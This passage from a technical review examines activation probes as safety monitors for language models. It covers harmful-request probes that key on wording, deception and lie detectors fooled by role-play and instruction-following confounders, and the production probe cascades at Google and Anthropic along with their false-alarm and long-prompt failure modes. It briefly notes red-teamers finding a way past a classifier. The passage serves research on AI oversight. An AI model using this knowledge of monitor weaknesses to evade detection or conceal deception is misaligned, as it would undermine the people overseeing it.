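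When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the same kind of labelled answers, its direct answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, although the probe was 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Fine-tuning changes the model and gives it more freedom to fit the labels than a linear probe has, but the result still shows that labelled examples alone can produce much of the advantage that people attribute to hidden states.

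Poor calibration can't explain every gap between output confidence and probes. For Qwen3-8B, output confidence had an AUROC of 0.650, while a probe had 0.829. Recalibrating a single confidence score doesn't change its AUROC if the scores stay in the same order. However, a classifier trained on the whole output distribution might have closed some of the gap.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal is output confidence. The probes predicted a model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. On the smallest version of GPT-2, the rank correlation between probe score and loss was 0.514. It fell to 0.289 after controlling for the model's highest output probability and the norm of the hidden state, and to 0.211 after also controlling for the entropy of the output distribution.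 Across 14 models, the first two controls removed 60% of the correlation on average, ranging from 44% to 76%.

When a model gives one token a probability of 0.99, its loss is usually close to zero. Output confidence therefore predicts loss almost by definition, and any probe that predicts loss will inevitably overlap somewhat with output confidence. So the 60% figure doesn't show that output confidence would explain the same share of a probe's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

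The remaining signal varied greatly between models. It nearly vanished in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters but survived in one with 1 billion. In the Pythia models, which were trained in the same way at different sizes, it depended on the number of layers and attention heads. Gekhman and colleagues also found their smallest gap in a Llama model, though they measured something different. Carmichael also reports that a probe flagging 20% of cases caught about one in eight of the errors that confidence monitoring missed. This result is hard to interpret, because flagging 20% of cases at random would catch about one in five.

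The choice of baseline can even reverse a conclusion, as two versions of the same paper suggest. In the first, *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers to fifty questions. They then used this direction to choose among the options in multiple-choice tests. Across five models, this beat choosing the option with the highest output probability by up to 32 percentage points on the knowledge tests ARC-Challenge and MMLU, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. They concluded that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the output uses.

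The current abstract, under a title that includes "Mostly Not", covers 12 models and reaches the opposite conclusion. The direction now does worse than the output baseline in all 36 comparisons on tests of knowledge, and TruthfulQA is the exception. The baseline in the first version was low, with three small models scoring 35% to 44% on ARC-Challenge, where guessing among four options gives 25%. A better way of reading the models' answers may therefore explain the reversal.

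TruthfulQA differs because its questions invite popular misconceptions. Models often give these a high output probability, and in the first version, choosing the most probable option was right only 29% to 40% of the time. A direction fitted to fifty labelled examples can correct this consistent bias, or it can reflect how true answers in this dataset are usually phrased. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that hidden states contain information about whether an answer is true, but that probes for it generalise only between tasks that need similar skills. Servedio et al. (2025) argue that many earlier studies relied on unrealistic synthetic statements, which limits what those studies show about text that models write themselves.

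## Probes on new data and in live systems

A probe used as a detector, like the one for sleeper agents, can be useful even if the model doesn't use the information the probe relies on. It can flag harmful requests or deceptive answers as long as the correlation it relies on holds for the inputs it will be run on.

A probe stays accurate on new data only if the signal it reads stays correlated with the property it is meant to detect, which is a demanding condition. In the earlier example of a model that stores only whether a statement resembles common sentences, a truth probe was right 90% of the time because resemblance and truth agreed that often. Among popular misconceptions they might agree only 30% of the time, and the probe's accuracy would fall to 30% even though it reads resemblance as well as before. Evidence that a model uses a signal gives some reason to expect the correlation to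 last. If a model can deceive only by using a certain direction, that direction will be active whenever it deceives. But the model may have other ways to deceive, so the probe still needs testing on new data.

### Harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the hidden state of each request's last token. The harmless requests came from the Alpaca dataset and the harmful ones from BeaverTailsEval. With Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, the probe correctly classified 99.6% of held-out requests from these datasets. But it detected only 29.5% of the requests in HarmBench and 34.2% of those in AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests. It also flagged 15.4% of the requests in Dolly, a dataset of harmless requests.

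After a drop like this, a probe may still rank harmful requests above harmless ones. If it does, and all its scores are simply lower on the new data, a lower cut-off solves the problem. Some of the results make this explanation unlikely, because the probes flagged harmless requests more often than harmful ones. When the harmful training examples came from a dataset called ForbiddenQuestions, the probe on Gemma-3-4B flagged 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 9.4% of the harmless ones in Dolly. The probe on the larger Gemma-3-27B flagged none of HarmBench and 10.2% of Dolly.

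To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences. These scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, mostly above 95%, so word counts are enough to do well on that data. This doesn't show that the probes rely on wording, and the comparison didn't include new datasets.

In a more direct test, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Gemma-3-4B, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, had labelled 99.0% of the original test requests correctly, but it labelled only 24.4% of the altered AdvBench requests as harmless. After GPT-4o had also rephrased them, the figure rose to 82.7%. Probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words,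 such as "How to kill a Python process".

The probes thus relied heavily on phrasing and vocabulary. Their training data made this more likely because the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources, much as each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark in Sahoo and colleagues' experiment. A probe might do much better if its training data also included harmless requests that look harmful.

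### Falsehoods and deception

Tests of truth probes on realistic text have also been less encouraging than the original studies. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, built plausible true and false sentences from data tables and made other test sets from language models' answers to questions. With two open models, they only partly confirmed earlier findings, and generalising to model-written text remained difficult.

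Lie detectors must also handle models that say false things while playing a character. The most detailed test of this is *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which uses 8,916 answers from three models, half given as the ordinary assistant and half given while playing one of 15 roles, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says.

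The retest included three probes for detecting strategic deception that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. They trained the first on true scientific statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and the second on short stories in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. The third probe's direction is the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" after the question "Are you being deceptive?", so it has no training set in the usual sense.

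In the first version, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it. Every lie came with a role prompt and every true answer with the standard assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. In a second version, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same role prompt. They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it. For example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

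The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Below 0.5, a probe ranks false answers above true ones more often than not.

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same role prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories with a motive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
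| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first probe did well until both answers had the same prompt, and then fell below chance. The third probe mostly ranked answers in the wrong order in the first test. Reversing its direction would raise its score on that test to 0.804 but lower its score on the second test from 0.655 to 0.345, so neither direction works for both tests.

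The formatting test gives the clearest evidence of a confounder. Eight of the nine existing probes had AUROCs below 0.4, and one of these scored 0.032, so it ranked the wrong answer above the correct one in 97% of pairs. These eight probes evidently responded to whether the answer followed the instructions, which usually accompanies honesty in their training data.

The role-play results are more open to dispute. A model that plays a flat-earther on request isn't obviously deceiving anyone, so a deception probe that ignores its false statements may be working as intended. Von Klinski and colleagues defend their definition on safety grounds, arguing that users see the same false content whatever the reason.

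The last row of the table is their own probe. They started with the truth-probe statements used by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger and colleagues, then added a third topic and questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. In those questions, the false answer both follows the instruction and is more likely. The perfect score on the formatting test is expected because they designed the training data to remove that confounder. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 in the role-play test is more informative because the training data contained no such roles. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, an existing probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar tests, but had an AUROC of 0.171 when both answers followed the same role prompt.

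A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies when false alarms have to be rare. Suppose the scores for lies and for honest answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the cut-off allows false alarms on 1% of honest answers. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 catches 72% of lies, one with 0.94 catches 45%, and one with 0.82 catches 15%.

### Google's probes for Gemini

False alarms are a serious problem for developers, because nearly all requests are harmless. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. The experiments used hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

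The training data included harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened. Kramár and colleagues chose the cut-off that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions.

Long prompts were the hardest change to handle. A simple linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose an attack takes up 50 tokens that score 4 each, and all other tokens score −1. The average is −0.75 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but −0.9997 in a prompt with 900,000 other tokens, which is almost the same as the −1 average of a prompt with no attack.

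An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. With a single set of weights, its score is

Σ_j exp(q · y_j)(v · y_j) / Σ_j exp(q · y_j)

where y_j is token j's hidden state after a small neural network has transformed it, v scores the token and q determines its weight. If each attack token has 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, the score in the example is 3.4 for the short prompt but −0.96 for the long one. The ordinary tokens outweigh the attack by sheer number.

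The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes this weighted average for every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. In the example, that result is 4 regardless of the prompt's length. But a longer prompt has more windows that could trigger a false alarm. If each window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering one, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of causing a false alarm.

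The table shows error rates in percent. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Detector | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 8.63 |
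| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
| Selected probe (ten-token windows) | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 2.04 |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. The selected probe was trained only on short prompts. Running it takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed for a language model to read every prompt, because Gemini has already computed the hidden states. The probe did worse on conversations that turn malicious over several turns, missing 26% of these attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

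The last column also includes these conversations and several other test sets. Its values can be calculated from the published error rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2 instead of the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the weighted error would be about 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the probe would still be somewhat worse.

Even small false-alarm rates matter at this scale. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and the selected probe has the same error rates as it did on short prompts. In a million prompts, it would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only about 1.3% of its flags would be correct. Refusing every flagged prompt would mostly affect innocent users, which is a reason to have a second classifier check the flagged prompts.

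### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic first guarded its Claude models with separate language models that checked users' messages and Claude's answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), these checks increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds a linear probe that runs before a single language-model classifier. This system is meant to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

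The probe reads the concatenated activations of all layers and produces a new score after every token. The score has to be usable before the answer is complete, but the training labels apply only to whole conversations. If two conversations begin identically and only one becomes harmful, ordinary cross-entropy would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, although the opening is harmless.

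To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that a single odd token has little effect. They then weight the loss at each position t by

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

where z_t is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions s in the conversation. If ten positions score −3 and one scores 3, that one position has 98% of the weight. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening of a harmful conversation a low score at almost no cost. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation has a large weight and thus a high cost. In use, a running average replaces the 16-token average because it requires storing only one number.

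In an example with open models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the conversation. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them helps because their errors overlap less than those of two language-model classifiers.

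From December 2025 to January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores conversations without acting on the results. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred of the conversations passed on were flagged. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation that a single language-model classifier would need to check everything.

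The probe accounts for little of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the 2025 design refused 0.073% of traffic, and a two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%. The probe's clearest benefit is lower compute use.

Nobody can tell from real traffic how many harmful conversations the system missed, because the correct label for each conversation is unknown. The best evidence comes from testers who spent about 1,700 hours trying to get past the system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one method that produced detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

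### Tools that turn activations into text

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more attention to monitoring activations. As models become more capable, they may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text may reveal fewer problems. Lindsey says Anthropic runs monitors in production built on tools that translate activations into text. These tools are not probes, and Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

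That judgement concerns translation tools, not linear probes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns an activation into a description, and a second reconstructs the activation from the description alone. The two are trained together, without labelled examples, to make the reconstruction accurate. Their descriptions can reveal things nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe tests only for what a researcher chose in advance. However, the descriptions are harder to check than a probe, whose accuracy is easy to measure on labelled data.

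### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

Anthropic's probe forwards conversations with high scores. Its threshold is low, so these probably include many borderline cases, but the probe does not use uncertainty to select them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system that also uses activation probes in its first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer. Later layers include an investigative agent and a human response.

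Kramár and colleagues tested a rule that depends on the probe's uncertainty. Prompts that score below a lower threshold count as harmless, those that score above an upper threshold count as attacks, and a language model decides the cases in between. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. But the margins of error were wide, and the researchers found the best thresholds on the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. They don't describe this combination as part of the live system.

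A score between two thresholds reflects only one kind of uncertainty. Suppose a system sends an input to the language model only when the probe gives it a probability between 10% and 90%. If a new kind of attack gets a probability of 3%, the language model never receives it. This can easily happen with a linear probe, because its score doesn't change when a hidden state moves at right angles to the probe's weights. A hidden state can therefore be very different from all the training examples and still get a confident score.

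GPP's variance could help when such a hidden state is at right angles to the labelled ones, because the variance stays high there. A rule that sends every high-variance input to the language model would send the attack, but it would also send unfamiliar harmless inputs. If users suddenly adopted a new document format, the variance might rise for much of the traffic, which would increase the cost of running the language model.

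So far, the evidence that measured uncertainty increases on new data comes only from images. GPP's test with random noise was easy, and Lehmann and colleagues' result on clouded satellite images could reflect lower confidence on all images. To test the idea on harmful requests, a researcher could train GPP on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca, set a variance limit that only 1% of held-out requests exceed, and then measure what share of missed HarmBench attacks and what share of harmless Dolly requests exceed it.

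Such a measure would miss some kinds of change. In the formatting test, the wrong answer "[11]" follows the instructions, as honest answers usually do in the training data, so its hidden state may lie close to theirs. GPP would then classify the answer as honest with low variance. Adding similar examples would lower the variance further without correcting the mistake. Correcting it would require examples in which honest answers break the instructions or dishonest ones follow them, like those that von Klinski and colleagues added.
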